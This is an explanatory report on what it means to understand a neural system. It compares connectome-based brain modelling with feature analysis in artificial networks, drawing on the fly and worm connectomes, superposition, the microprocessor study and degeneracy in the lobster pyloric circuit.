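# What Counts as Understanding a Neural System: Rebuilding Function from Wiring and from Learned Features

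## What are a wiring diagram and a learned feature?

Neuroscientists study brains. Mechanistic interpretability is a younger field that studies artificial neural networks, the trained programs behind chatbots and image classifiers. Researchers in both fields want to explain how large numbers of simple connected units produce the behaviour of the whole, and they often hold that no one understands such a system until someone can build a working equivalent. But they start with very different data. For a few small animals, neuroscientists have a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which, usually with a count of the synapses between each pair. Interpretability researchers have all the numbers that define a network, and they search these for features, the properties of the input that the network represents internally.

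### From brain tissue to a connectome

A neuron is a cell with long, thin branches and a voltage across its membrane that rises and falls with the signals it receives. Most of those signals arrive at chemical synapses, where one neuron releases a substance (a neurotransmitter) that crosses a narrow gap and pushes the next neuron's voltage up (excitation) or down (inhibition). At an electrical synapse, or gap junction, channels join two cells directly and current flows between them. Signals cross a chemical synapse in one direction, while models usually treat a gap junction as two-way. Neurons also release chemicals that diffuse outside synapses, and a connectome does not show this extrasynaptic signalling.

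Most connectomes are made from electron microscope images, which are sharp enough to show the finest branches of neurons and the synapses on them. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues, 2024) maps the brain of one female fruit fly, *Drosophila melanogaster*, using existing electron microscope images of very thin slices. The images have a resolution of 4 nanometres within each slice and 40 nanometres between slices. Software aligned the slices into a single volume and traced each neuron through it, a step called segmentation. Separate software marked the chemical synapses, each as a pair of sending and receiving sites. People then corrected the tracing by hand, which took about 33 person-years.

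The finished map has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. The software detected about 130 million synapses, but the team could attach only 44.7% of the receiving sites to a corrected neuron, because most of those sites are on fine twigs that the segmentation leaves as loose fragments. Errors like these matter least where two neurons share many synapses, so Dorkenwald and colleagues generally counted a connection only if it had at least five, which left 2.7 million connections. The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* explains that the map, at its simplest, is a table of numbers with about 139,000 rows and as many columns, most of it zeros. At the five-synapse threshold, roughly one in 7,200 possible sender-receiver pairs has a nonzero entry.

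The oldest connectome, that of the roundworm *C. elegans*, is far smaller. Biologists published it in 1986 after a decade of work, in which they traced neurons with felt-tip pens on printed images (Kyllmann and Keesey, 2026, *Connectomes*). An adult hermaphrodite worm has 302 neurons. *Synchronization properties in C. elegans* (2026) counts 279 in the main body, 20 in the pharynx (the feeding organ) and 3 with no synaptic connections, along with 6,393 chemical synapses and 890 gap junctions. The fly map leaves out gap junctions because the images were not sharp enough to show them. A later map covers both the brain and the nerve cord of a male fly, 166,691 neurons in all, and took about 44 person-years to correct (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025, *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*).

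### The rate equation

A connectome is static. To get activity out of it, a modeller has to add a rule for the dynamics, meaning how the activity of the neurons changes over time given their inputs and their present state. The standard simple rule is the rate equation. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, used a version of it that, with one symbol renamed, reads:

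τᵢ · dVᵢ/dt = −Vᵢ + bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ f(Vⱼ) + eᵢ

Here Vᵢ is the activity of neuron i (a voltage in this model, a firing rate in many others) and dVᵢ/dt is how fast it changes. Without any input, only −Vᵢ + bᵢ remains on the right side of the equation. This is negative when the activity is above the baseline bᵢ and positive when it is below, so the activity drifts back to the baseline. The time constant τᵢ sets how quickly this happens. If τᵢ is 50 milliseconds, a neuron that starts 10 units above its baseline is about 3.7 units above it 50 milliseconds later.

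The sum is the total input from other neurons. The function f is zero when the sending neuron's activity is below a threshold and rises in proportion above it. The weight wᵢⱼ then scales what neuron j passes on to neuron i. The last term, eᵢ, is the outside stimulus, which in this model reaches only the light-sensing cells. For example, suppose a neuron has a baseline of 1, no outside stimulus, and two inputs, one with activity 4 and weight 0.5 and the other with activity −2 and weight 3. If the threshold is zero, the second input is below it and contributes nothing, however large its weight, so the neuron settles at 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3.

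Each weight has three ingredients:

wᵢⱼ = αᵢⱼ × σᵢⱼ × Nᵢⱼ

Nᵢⱼ is the number of synapses from j to i, σᵢⱼ is +1 for excitation or −1 for inhibition, and αᵢⱼ is the strength of a single synapse. Of these, a connectome directly provides only Nᵢⱼ.

| Symbol | Meaning | Does a connectome supply it? |
|---|---|---|
| Nᵢⱼ | Number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i | Yes, apart from errors in the map |
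| σᵢⱼ | Excitation or inhibition | Not from the wiring; modellers infer it from the neurotransmitter |
| αᵢⱼ | Strength of one synapse | No |
| τᵢ | Time constant | No |
| bᵢ | Baseline | No |
| f | Threshold function | No; the modeller chooses it |
| eᵢ | Outside stimulus | No; the experimenter sets it |

The sign of a connection, meaning whether it excites or inhibits, is the borderline case. For the whole fly brain, Dorkenwald and colleagues used software predictions of each neuron's neurotransmitter, made from the microscope images. They assumed that neurons releasing acetylcholine excite and those releasing GABA or glutamate inhibit. Lappalainen and colleagues relied mainly on gene expression data for each cell type, and had to guess for a minority of types.

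Synapse strength is harder to determine from a connectome, since a synapse count gives at best a relative weight. In the model of Lappalainen and colleagues, five synapses from a cell of type Mi1 onto a cell of type T4 are half as strong as ten synapses between another such pair. But the connectome doesn't show whether five synapses from Mi1 are stronger or weaker than five from a different type, Tm3. It also doesn't show the intrinsic parameters, which are properties of a single neuron such as its time constant, baseline, threshold and gain (how steeply its output rises with its input).

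Lappalainen and colleagues assumed that all cells of a type share the same values, but their model of 45,669 neurons still had 734 unknown numbers: 65 time constants, 65 baselines and 604 synapse strengths. They found values for these by training the model on a task. Networks with identical wiring can behave differently when these numbers differ. *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* analyses this situation.

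### Artificial networks and their features

When the activity in the rate equation stops changing, the equation reduces to something close to the arithmetic of an artificial neuron. An artificial neuron multiplies each input by a weight, adds the results and a constant called the bias, and usually passes the total through a simple function. A common choice is ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. It has the same shape as the threshold in the fly model. The number a neuron produces for a given input is its activation. The network's architecture specifies how many neurons there are, how they are arranged in layers, which feed which, and through what function.

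A network gets its weights and biases from training rather than from a programmer. Training starts from random values, runs examples through the network, measures the error of the output, and changes every weight and bias slightly in the direction that would reduce the error. After very many such steps, the network performs its task. Developers design the training process, but *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) stresses that in almost all cases they do not know what mechanisms it has produced.

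The search for those mechanisms began with single neurons. In 2020 Nick Cammarata and colleagues started *Circuits*, a series of articles in the online journal Distill, proposing to study the roughly 10,000 neurons of the image classifier InceptionV1 one by one. Some neurons had a plain meaning. For example, the group found curve-detecting neurons in every vision model they explored in detail. A curve at a given place in an image is a feature, and the neurons that detect it receive weighted input from neurons that respond to simpler things. A circuit is a set of features and the weighted connections between them that together perform a computation.

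The definition of a feature is less settled than the examples suggest. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three. The first, any function of the input, is too broad because it includes "cat plus car", which seems to be a mixture of two features. The second, a property that people understand, is too narrow because it excludes properties that only a network has discovered, such as an unfamiliar chemical structure that helps to predict how a protein folds. They preferred the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably give its own neuron, but conceded that it is slightly circular. This report uses the term more loosely, to mean a property of the input that a network represents internally, either as the activity of one neuron or as a direction across many.

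A feature is described as a direction because many neurons have no single meaning. Sharkey and colleagues cite polysemantic neurons, which respond to several kinds of feature, in both brains and artificial networks. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the famous "Jennifer Aniston neuron" in humans also responded to pictures of Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*. A direction avoids this problem because it doesn't have to line up with any single neuron. For example, the activations of two neurons can be plotted as a point on a sheet of paper, and a feature can be an arrow at any angle on that sheet. The more of the feature is present, the further the point lies along the arrow.

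Arrows can also outnumber neurons, an arrangement called superposition. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with three colours and two neurons. Each colour gets an arrow of length 1, and the arrows point to the corners of an equilateral triangle:

- red: (1, 0)
- green: (−0.5, 0.87)
- blue: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first number in each pair is the first neuron's activation, and the second number is the second neuron's. The first neuron's activation goes up for red and down for green and blue. The second's goes up for green, down for blue, and does not change for red, so neither neuron stands for a colour.

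We read a colour back by multiplying each of the two activations by the matching number in that colour's arrow and adding the results. For pure red, the activations are (1, 0) and the readings are 1 for red, −0.5 for green and −0.5 for blue. The two false readings are interference, which occurs because three arrows share two dimensions. ReLU sets both to zero, leaving only red. With red and green both fully on, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the readings are 0.5 for red, 0.5 for green and −1 for blue. After ReLU, the right two colours remain, at half strength. But with all three colours fully on, the arrows cancel and the activations are (0, 0), the same as when no colour is present, so white can't be distinguished from black.

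So the scheme works only if few features are active at once, a condition called sparsity. With at most two of the three colours present, every pair of activations corresponds to exactly one colour mixture. Larger networks have much more room for features because, although a space with n dimensions has only n directions at right angles, the number of directions nearly at right angles grows exponentially with n. When directions are only nearly at right angles, some of the interference is positive, but a small negative bias can remove it before ReLU acts. Ivanitskiy and colleagues proved that, for the most evenly spread arrangements of arrows and for features that are either on or off, such a readout identifies any set of active features up to a maximum size that grows with the square root of the number of neurons.

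Training can produce these arrangements without anyone designing them. Elhage and colleagues gave small networks five features of unequal importance to store in two dimensions. When the features were usually all present, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles to each other. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in opposing pairs, and at 90% it stored all five as a pentagon. These were toy networks trained on artificial data, and Elhage and colleagues thought it very unclear how far the results apply to real networks. If they do apply, individual neurons are the wrong units to read, and researchers must first recover the directions that represent features. One method uses sparse autoencoders, small networks trained to rewrite activity as a sum of a few features from a large learned dictionary.

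### What a copy requires

All the parts of an artificial network can be inspected, even when its features are obscure. Its architecture, weights and biases completely determine its behaviour, so a duplicate of the file gives the same output when run on the same input with the same random draws, if the program makes any, apart from tiny rounding differences between machines. Duplicating every part and setting is therefore easy, even for someone who has never heard of a neuron, but it does not explain how the network works. Researchers can also read every activation, change any weight and run the network again, a degree of access that Sharkey and colleagues say biology does not offer.

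A connectome only partly specifies a neural system. *Learning dynamic representations of the functional connectome in neurobiological networks* compares it to the architecture of an artificial network, which seems about right as a starting point. A connectome gives the architecture and a rough indication of the size of the weights, but not the biases or time constants. An artificial network specified only this far would have to be retrained before it did anything useful. Even this comparison overstates how much a connectome specifies, because chemical synapses, gap junctions and extrasynaptic signals form separate networks over the same neurons, and which connections are in use at a given moment depends on the animal's state.

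Kyllmann and Keesey call connectomes necessary but not sufficient for understanding a nervous system. The missing information they list includes the excitability of each membrane and the way synapses change with experience. Lappalainen and colleagues note that no method yet measures the dynamical properties of every neuron and synapse in a circuit whose wiring is known. Slicing a brain for the microscope also destroys it, so researchers must guess any value they didn't record beforehand or take it from other animals, whose wiring is similar but not identical. Even copying a brain is therefore hard, and nobody has yet copied the worm's nervous system, which has 302 neurons.

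## What does it mean to say that understanding requires being able to build?

Researchers who judge understanding by the ability to build often quote the physicist Richard Feynman: "What I cannot create, I do not understand." Feynman wrote this on a blackboard at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech) shortly before he died in February 1988. A photograph in the Caltech Archives, *Richard Feynman's blackboard at time of his death* (1988, negative 1.10-29), shows the wording.

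Feynman's line has since become a motto for making things. When Craig Venter's team announced the first cell run by a synthetic genome in 2010, its DNA contained a coded message that misquoted the line as "What I cannot build, I cannot understand". Grant reported in *News in a nutshell* that Caltech sent a photograph of Feynman's blackboard and Venter promised a correction. Scientific American's *Feynman on Biology* notes that synthetic biologists quote this line more than any other by Feynman, although he was a theorist, and theorists mostly create equations.

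Feynman seems to have meant working a result out for oneself when he wrote "create" on the board, though he did not define the word there. *How to teach me physics* (Heras, 2017) quotes him as saying that his way of studying was "to understand something by trying to work it out", which he equated with creating it. He would take a hint about the direction and find the details himself. Heras gives no reference for this passage, but people who knew Feynman describe the same habit. Laurie Brown, a former pupil whom Heras also quotes, recalled that creativity meant to Feynman "working things out from the beginning". The computer scientist Ed Fredkin, who spent a year trading lessons with Feynman, found him very hard to teach. Fredkin remembered that Feynman wanted only a few hints about the problem and got angry if someone gave him the answer (Hey, 1999, *Richard Feynman and computation*).

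Feynman also applied this standard to himself. In his published lectures he apologised for having no elementary explanation of the spin-statistics rule, which links a particle's spin to the way identical particles behave together. He thought this probably meant that physicists did not completely understand the principle. Hey recalls in *Memories of Richard Feynman* that some twenty years later Feynman demonstrated a new explanation with his belt. He had needed a derivation, since there was nothing to assemble. Another line on the same blackboard, "Know how to solve every problem that has been solved" (also the title of a McGill Library post), fits the reading that he meant deriving results rather than assembling things. Feynman doesn't seem to have had brains in mind either. John Hopfield, who taught a course on computation with him and invented a well-known kind of neural network, found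 it curious that Feynman had no interest in building models of the brain.

### Necessary and sufficient

Feynman's sentence implies that being able to create a thing is necessary for understanding it, but not that it is sufficient. Bakers, for example, made good bread for thousands of years before anyone knew what yeast was.

If understanding a nervous system requires being able to build one, then a failed attempt by someone with the right materials and tools reveals a gap in understanding. A successful attempt proves understanding only if being able to build is sufficient for it. People who quote Feynman to praise a successful simulation rely on this second claim, which he did not write on his blackboard.

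Even the first claim is doubtful if "create" means assembling an object, since astronomers can explain why stars shine but cannot make a star. They can, however, use the physics of gases and nuclear reactions to calculate roughly how bright a star of a given mass should be. Feynman meant "create" in this sense, which makes the claim much easier to accept.

Philosophers of science make a similar distinction. Thompson (2021), in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence*, discusses the view that scientists can't understand a phenomenon unless they can use a theory of it. Thompson accepts that this ability may be necessary but denies that it is sufficient, since a person can use a theory that is wrong.

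### The broken radio

In *Can a biologist fix a radio?*, the biologist Yuri Lazebnik (2002) proposed repair as the test of understanding. He worried that in research on cell death, the more facts biologists collected, the less they seemed to understand. After more than 23,000 publications on a single protein, p53, its function only seemed more mysterious. To test biologists' methods on a problem with a known solution, he imagined them trying to repair an old transistor radio with about a hundred components.

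The biologists would first get a grant to buy many identical working radios. They would sort the parts by shape and colour, then remove them one at a time, or fire metal particles at the radios, and see what broke. One researcher would find that the music stops without a certain long metal object and name it the Most Important Component. Another would find a graphite object that some radios need instead and name it the Really Important Component. An engineer would presumably recognise both objects as aerials, but the biologists would argue over which mattered more until someone found the switch that determines which one the radio uses.

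The biologists would eventually have a catalogue of every part and connection, and a record of what happens when each part is missing. They could then replace a visibly burnt component. But a radio can also fail because several of its tunable components are out of tune, which doesn't show in their appearance or connections. Lazebnik thought the biologists would need extraordinary luck to fix such a radio. A connectome leaves the same difficulty, because the wiring of a nervous system does not reveal its time constants or thresholds.

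Lazebnik thought an engineer could fix the radio because of the language engineers use. A circuit diagram follows standard rules, so every engineer reads it the same way, and it gives the key values of each component, such as the capacity of a capacitor. An engineer can therefore calculate what the radio should do and compare this with what it does. Lazebnik's own radio stayed broken, partly because its diagram was lost. Biologists' diagrams had arrows between proteins but no quantities, so biologists could predict very little from them. Lazebnik wanted an explanation to be a formal description that people can calculate with. *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014) adds that an engineer who has traced out a circuit diagram has enough information to reproduce the radio's function.

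Repair is an uneven test of understanding, though. Replacing a burnt part takes almost none, while retuning several parts at once takes a lot.

### Four kinds of working equivalent

"Building a working equivalent" can mean at least four things, and people arguing about brain simulations often switch between these meanings. This report proposes the division below and illustrates it with a simple thermostat.

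The thermostat contains a strip of two metals that bends as the temperature changes. When the room cools to 19°C, the strip touches a contact and turns the heater on. A small magnet then holds the strip against the contact, so it pulls free only at 21°C. Between those temperatures, the heater stays as it was, on or off. A screw adjusts the position of the contact.

A **copy** duplicates every part and setting. A machinist could copy a thermostat by measuring each piece, making another like it and turning the screw to the same position, without knowing what the device is for. The two thermostats might still behave differently for a short time. In a room at 20°C, one could have the heater on and the other off, because a copy of the parts and settings need not start in the same state. Once the states match, a complete copy behaves like the original and responds to damage in the same way, but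 the machinist still can't explain how it works. Thompson illustrates the limits of this approach with an old joke that the best material model of a cat is another cat, or preferably the same one. Venter's synthetic genome was close to a copy. Besides its deliberate watermarks, it differed from the natural genome at 19 sites, all apparently harmless (Gibson 2010).

A **behavioural equivalent** gives the same outputs as the original, however it works inside. A digital sensor and a chip programmed with the numbers 19 and 21 would switch the heater at the same moments as the strip and magnet. But if someone removed the magnet, the original's two switching temperatures would move closer together, and no one could predict this from studying the chip. Thompson describes a similar complaint about using artificial networks as models of the brain. A network trained to classify natural sounds can predict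 activity in the auditory system better than the best hand-designed model, but critics object that scientists now have a second system they don't understand.

A **mechanistic equivalent** has named parts that match parts of the original and respond the same way when altered. It could be a computer model with separate numbers for how far the strip bends per degree, how strongly the magnet pulls and where the screw is set. If the magnet's pull were set to zero, the gap between the switching temperatures would disappear in the model, as it does in the device. But the modeller may have found all three numbers by trying thousands of combinations until the model matched recordings of the original. Such fitting can hide an incomplete explanation, because errors in the fitted values can offset whatever the model leaves out.

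A **rebuild from an explanation** uses no recordings. An engineer who has never seen the thermostat reads a page on how it works, along with the two temperatures at which it should switch, then chooses suitable metals, calculates the size of the magnet and builds one. If it works, the page contained what mattered. The page must also describe this thermostat, because instructions for the digital version would produce a working device without explaining anything about the strip. A rebuild therefore has to pass the same tests of altered parts as a mechanistic equivalent. This fourth kind is the closest to what Feynman meant and the hardest to achieve.

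### A microprocessor as a test animal

Lazebnik's radio was a thought experiment. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) ran a real experiment on a more complicated device, the MOS 6502, a processor used in the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, the Atari game console. Another group had already dissolved the casing of several chips in acid, photographed the silicon under a microscope and traced the wiring between 3,510 transistors, which are tiny electrical switches. That group then built a simulator that computes the state of every transistor and the voltage on every wire. Jonas and Kording used it to run the opening seconds of three games, *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*, without player input. They treated the chip as an animal and each game as one of its behaviours.

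A processor is a useful test case because we already know how it works. It fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it into signals that switch other modules on and off. Some of these modules are registers, which hold numbers, and another does arithmetic. The arithmetic module contains an adder made from one-bit adders, which are made from logic gates of a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording wanted to see whether the standard methods of neuroscience would lead researchers towards this description.

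The first analysis used the wiring around three of the chip's registers. An algorithm that sorts cells into types by their connections found several groups of transistors there. One group stored information from one clock tick to the next, and others mostly inverted signals. These groups are real patterns, but they did not help identify the chip's modules. They mixed local with global features of the circuit, and the chip has only one physical type of transistor.

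In a lesion study, researchers damage part of an animal's brain and see what the animal can no longer do. Jonas and Kording next tried this on the processor by forcing each transistor in turn to stay on and checking whether the game still drew its first frame.

| Effect of disabling one transistor | Number of transistors |
|---|---|
| All three games fail | 1,560 |
| Two games fail | 200 |
| One game fails | 186 |

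Disabling any one of the remaining transistors, about 45% of the total, stopped none of the games. The 186 belong to simple general-purpose circuits such as adders, which one game happened to need while starting up and the others did not, so it would be a mistake to call some of them *Donkey Kong* transistors. The method identified which transistors were necessary for a behaviour, but not what they do.

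The tuning curves were also misleading. A tuning curve shows how strongly a neuron responds to different values of a stimulus. Jonas and Kording counted each switch from off to on as a "spike", the brief voltage pulse that many neurons use to signal, and plotted each transistor's spike rate against the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen. A few transistors were strongly and cleanly tuned to brightness, but none of the five they displayed is directly involved in setting it, and their link to the screen is highly nonlinear. The tuning probably came from differences between stages of the game.

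Transistors in the chip were correlated much as neurons are in brains. Among 64 transistors, most pairs had almost no correlation, but a model that assumed the transistors were independent badly mispredicted how often many of them switched together. Neuroscientists have found the same pattern in nervous tissue and hoped to use it to learn how neurons interact. However, very simple interactions produce it in the chip, so the pattern is weak evidence of what the interactions are. Average activity over small regions of the chip also had brain-like rhythms, which were only by-products of the computation.

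Another analysis, Granger causality, tests whether the past activity of one region helps predict the activity of another. It correctly detected that the registers influence the accumulator, where the results of arithmetic go. In *Pitfall*, however, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers.

In their last analysis, Jonas and Kording recorded all 3,510 transistors at once and applied dimensionality reduction, which summarises the activity of many units as a mixture of a few shared signals. They compared six of these shared signals with 25 signals whose purpose in the chip is known. Some of the six closely followed the chip's clock, and one followed the signal for switching between reading and writing memory. This was probably the study's most successful result, but knowing that a chip has a clock doesn't explain how it adds. The method allowed only linear mixtures and couldn't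 represent modules within modules, and the recordings were made while a game was starting up, which uses only some of what the processor can do.

### Is a chip a fair stand-in for a brain?

An obvious objection is that a brain is not a processor, and Jonas and Kording list many of the differences themselves. Neurons are analogue, slow and massively parallel, and a typical one has several orders of magnitude more inputs than a transistor. The brain evolved, while a small team designed the 6502 in a few years. Stanford University's *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* raises a deeper objection. Engineers are satisfied with a description of the chip as modules within modules, but nobody knows whether the brain has that structure. If it doesn't, a method could fail to find a chip's modules and still work well on brains.

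Jonas and Kording answer that many of the differences between the chip and a brain should make the chip easier to analyse. It has one type of transistor and no randomness, and the experimenter has complete access to it. They see little reason to expect the same methods to work better on a system that is larger, noisier and harder to reach. This argument is persuasive about the wiring and the correlations but less so about the lesions, because neuroscientists try to design tasks that isolate one ability, and booting a video game doesn't do that. Jonas and Kording concede that the lesions would have meant more if they had controlled which instructions the chip was running. They also concede that a theory would have helped, since someone who already knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one. So the study is good evidence that these methods can fail even with perfect data,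 but it can't show how often they fail on brains.

Jonas and Kording's study also shows that having a working copy of a system is not sufficient for understanding it. Before their first analysis, they already had a copy of the 6502 processor that ran the games from the wiring and the known behaviour of a single transistor. Anyone could run it without knowing that some of the transistors form an adder. One clear case is enough to show that a copy is not sufficient, so the reply that a processor is unlike a brain does not undermine the conclusion. People who understand the 6502 can do more than run a copy. Jonas and Kording point out that many electrical engineering students know several ways to build each of its modules.

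## Why does a wiring diagram not fix a network's dynamics?

Two model neurons that inhibit each other are enough to show the problem. Let x and y be their activities. Each neuron gets a constant drive of 1, and inhibition from the other neuron takes some of it away:

x′ = −x + max(0, 1 − g·y)

y′ = −y + max(0, 1 − g·x)

Here x′ is the rate at which x changes, g is the strength of both synapses, and max(0, …) is the threshold function. This is a version of the rate equation with each time constant set to 1. A connectome of the pair would show the same number of synapses in each direction.

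If g = 0.5, both neurons settle at about 0.67, because 1 − 0.5 × 0.67 is again about 0.67. Subtracting the second equation from the first shows why they end up equal. While both inputs are above zero, the difference x − y changes at the rate (g − 1)(x − y). When g = 0.5, this rate is −0.5(x − y), so the difference shrinks toward zero.

If g = 2, the neurons could in principle stay equal at 1/3 each, but now any difference x − y, however small, grows at a rate equal to itself. One neuron climbs to 1 and the other falls silent. They stay that way because the silent neuron's total input is 1 − 2 × 1 = −1, which the threshold turns into zero. Giving the silent neuron an extra input larger than 1 for long enough reverses the roles, and they stay reversed after the input ends. The pair is a memory switch, since its state depends on which neuron last received a strong extra input.

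A third behaviour appears if each neuron also tires. Let a be the first neuron's fatigue, which slowly follows its activity and reduces its input:

x′ = −x + max(0, 1 − g·y − b·a)

10·a′ = −a + x

The second neuron has its own fatigue, which follows the same rule. Suppose g = 2, b = 1.5 and x is active. As its fatigue builds up, x falls towards 0.4, where it subtracts only 2 × 0.4 = 0.8 from the other neuron's drive of 1. Meanwhile the silent neuron's fatigue fades. Once it is low enough, that neuron's input rises above zero, and it becomes active and soon silences x. The two then swap roles about every 16 time units, without any rhythmic input from outside.

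| Synaptic strength g | Effect of fatigue b | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | Both neurons settle at the same level |
| 2 | 0 | One neuron silences the other and stays on |
| 2 | 1.5 | The neurons take turns |

The wiring is the same in all three cases. The behaviour depends on the synaptic strength g and the intrinsic parameter b, neither of which a connectome shows.

Living neurons behave similarly. Physiologists took two neurons from a crustacean's stomatogastric ganglion, a cluster of about 30 neurons that drives the stomach muscles. The two cells had no synapses with each other, so a computer connected them by injecting the currents that mutual inhibition would produce. The cells then fired alternately, and changing either the strength of the artificial synapses or a single membrane current greatly changed the length of the cycle.

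Large networks can be just as sensitive. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Fundamental activity constraints lead to specific interpretations of the connectome*, studied a model of the visual areas of macaque cortex. At first, many neurons in the model's deeper layers hardly fired, unlike real ones. But raising the outside input to those layers by a few percent pushed the whole model into unrealistically high firing rates. The team corrected this with small changes to the connectivity that were within the uncertainty of the anatomical data, so the data were not precise enough to determine whether the model's activity would be realistic.

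### What a connectome omits or shows poorly

Some of the missing information is already familiar from the rate equation, but the full list is longer:

- The sign of a connection. In 2013, 27 years after the first map of the worm, biologists still did not know in general which of its chemical synapses excite and which inhibit.
- Synaptic strength, for which a synapse count is only a rough guide.
- Intrinsic parameters, which can differ even between neurons of one type.
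- Electrical synapses, which are hard to see in electron microscope images.
- Neuromodulators, the chemicals that carry extrasynaptic signals. They include dopamine, serotonin and many small proteins called neuropeptides, and they change how neurons and synapses work for seconds to hours.
- Plasticity, meaning changes in synaptic strength with use. Some take place within a fraction of a second, and others store memories.

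The worm's response to touch shows that synapse counts can be misleading. A light touch on the tail makes the worm speed forwards. The sensory neurons responsible, called PLM, form 31 synapses with 11 classes of neuron, but only one of those classes is essential for the response. PLM connects to it through only two gap junctions and two chemical synapses. For a touch on the head, the key link is two synapses out of 58. Biologists' early guesses about how signals flow through the worm's wiring were largely wrong.

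A correct wiring diagram can also be compatible with two opposite behaviours. The worm's two ADL sensory neurons detect a pheromone that other worms release. The chemical synapses of these neurons drive the worm away from the pheromone, while their gap junctions promote gathering with other worms. Which pathway dominates depends on the worm's sex and state, so nobody could predict the response from the wiring alone.

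Neuromodulators often determine which of these pathways is active, and they can do so without adding or removing synapses. *Beyond the connectome* (2012) describes how they change which neurons belong to a working circuit, with examples from crustaceans, worms, flies and the vertebrate retina. In the crustacean stomach, a neuron that normally fires with one rhythm can switch to another. In the retina, dopamine released around dawn closes some gap junctions and shifts the circuit from night vision to day vision.

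Biologists can map some of this signalling by other means. *The neuropeptidergic connectome of C. elegans* combines data on which neurons make each neuropeptide, which receptors it activates, and which neurons carry those receptors. The resulting draft map of "wireless" connections is dense, but it shows only possible routes. A modeller would also need to know how much of each neuropeptide is present at a given moment.

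### The Seung–Movshon debate

In April 2012, the neuroscientists Sebastian Seung and Anthony Movshon debated the value of connectomes at Columbia University. The question was "Does the brain's wiring make us who we are?" Seung, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, had written a popular book arguing for mapping every connection in a brain. Hutton reports in *Brain Brawl* that Seung hoped such maps would reveal the traces of memories and the wiring faults behind disorders such as schizophrenia and autism.

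Movshon, of New York University, did not object to collecting the data but doubted that they would explain much. One of his two main objections was to the scale of a connectome, which describes the individual connections of one animal, whereas he wanted to know what different brains of a species have in common. The other was that the physical parts of a system don't reveal the computation they carry out. For example, molecular switches inside neurons may help maintain memories, and a wiring diagram would not show them.

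Movshon also compared the brain to a computer, where studying the hardware reveals nothing about the software. Seung replied that a brain is not an electronic computer, according to NeuroDojo's *Brainbrawl round-up* (2012). His reply seems fair, because a desktop computer can run any program on the same circuits, while in a nervous system the pattern of connections is part of what determines the computation. Movshon himself later called the brain a specific-purpose machine.

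The most direct evidence either side had was the worm, whose connectome was then 26 years old. Movshon said that the connectome "by itself has not explained anything", though he granted that people had used it to build elegant experiments. Seung answered that the worm's neurons are technically difficult to record from. Carl Zimmer, one of the moderators, pointed out that this should not matter if Seung's hypothesis was right. Zimmer's point is hard to refute, because if wiring fixed function, biologists could work out a circuit's function from its wiring without recording from it.

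Researchers who used the worm's connectome every day thought Movshon had understated its value. Scientific American's *The Connectome Debate* describes how Martin Chalfie used the wiring diagram and earlier research to predict which neurons relay the touch signal that makes the worm move forwards or backwards. He then destroyed those neurons with a laser, and the predictions held. Cornelia Bargmann of Rockefeller University, who attended the debate, said that every experiment in her field starts from those diagrams. Yet she opposed a "Manhattan Project" for connectomes because, she said, "We are not quite good enough at reading them".

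These positions are compatible. Chalfie's result shows that a connectome can greatly narrow the search for the neurons behind a behaviour, though researchers still had to use a laser to find out which candidates mattered. Movshon was right that the map was not an explanation, but that is a weak argument against making the map.

### Many settings, one rhythm

In the two-neuron example, one wiring diagram produces several behaviours. The converse problem, called degeneracy, is that many different settings produce the same behaviour. Someone with the wiring diagram and a perfect record of the behaviour may therefore still be unable to work out which settings produced it.

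Prinz, Bucher and Marder (2004) measured how much a wiring diagram leaves undetermined about a circuit's dynamics. They used a model of the circuit behind the pyloric rhythm, a repeating movement of the stomach in crabs and lobsters. Groups of neurons in the stomatogastric ganglion fire bursts in a fixed order. A pacemaker group that includes the PD neurons fires first and inhibits the others. When the inhibition ends, the LP neuron rebounds and fires, followed by the PY neurons, and then the pacemaker fires again.

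The model has seven inhibitory synapses and three cells, one for each group. Prinz and colleagues gave each synapse five or six possible strengths, from zero to a value large enough to hold the receiving cell's voltage almost fixed while the synapse is active, for a total of 135,000 combinations. They also chose five versions of the pacemaker, five of LP and six of PY, which differ in their membrane currents but behave realistically in isolation. These give 150 combinations of cells. The team simulated all 20,250,000 possible networks.

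To judge the results, they used recordings from 99 lobsters to measure 15 features of the real rhythm, such as the length of a cycle and the delay between bursts. They accepted values within two standard deviations of the average.

| Test | Networks that passed | Share of all networks |
|---|---|---|
| The three cells burst in the right order | 4,047,375 | 20% |
| All 15 features are also within the lobsters' range | 452,516 | 2.2% |

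Almost 98% of the settings failed the stricter test, but those that passed had little in common. They included all 150 combinations of cells. Six of the seven synapses occurred at every strength tested, from absent to the maximum. The seventh, from LP to PY, was nearly always weak, as it is in the animal. Prinz and colleagues presented two networks with almost the same activity, although every setting shown differed at least threefold between them.

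Prinz and colleagues also applied a stricter criterion, in case the lobsters' range was too generous. They picked three of the successful networks, one fast, one medium and one slow, and looked for others within 10% of each on all 15 features. They found 534, 633 and 207 matches respectively, and most synapses in these groups still covered the whole range of strengths. The choice of pacemaker was more restricted, because the pacemaker largely sets the length of the cycle.

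In the same simulations, swapping the cells for other versions while keeping one fixed set of synaptic strengths could produce the correct rhythm, the reverse order of LP and PY, irregular bursts, or a PY cell that burst only on every second cycle. In another case, LP fired steadily while the other two cells were silent. Even a connectome that listed the strength of every synapse would not have been enough to predict the rhythm in these simulations.

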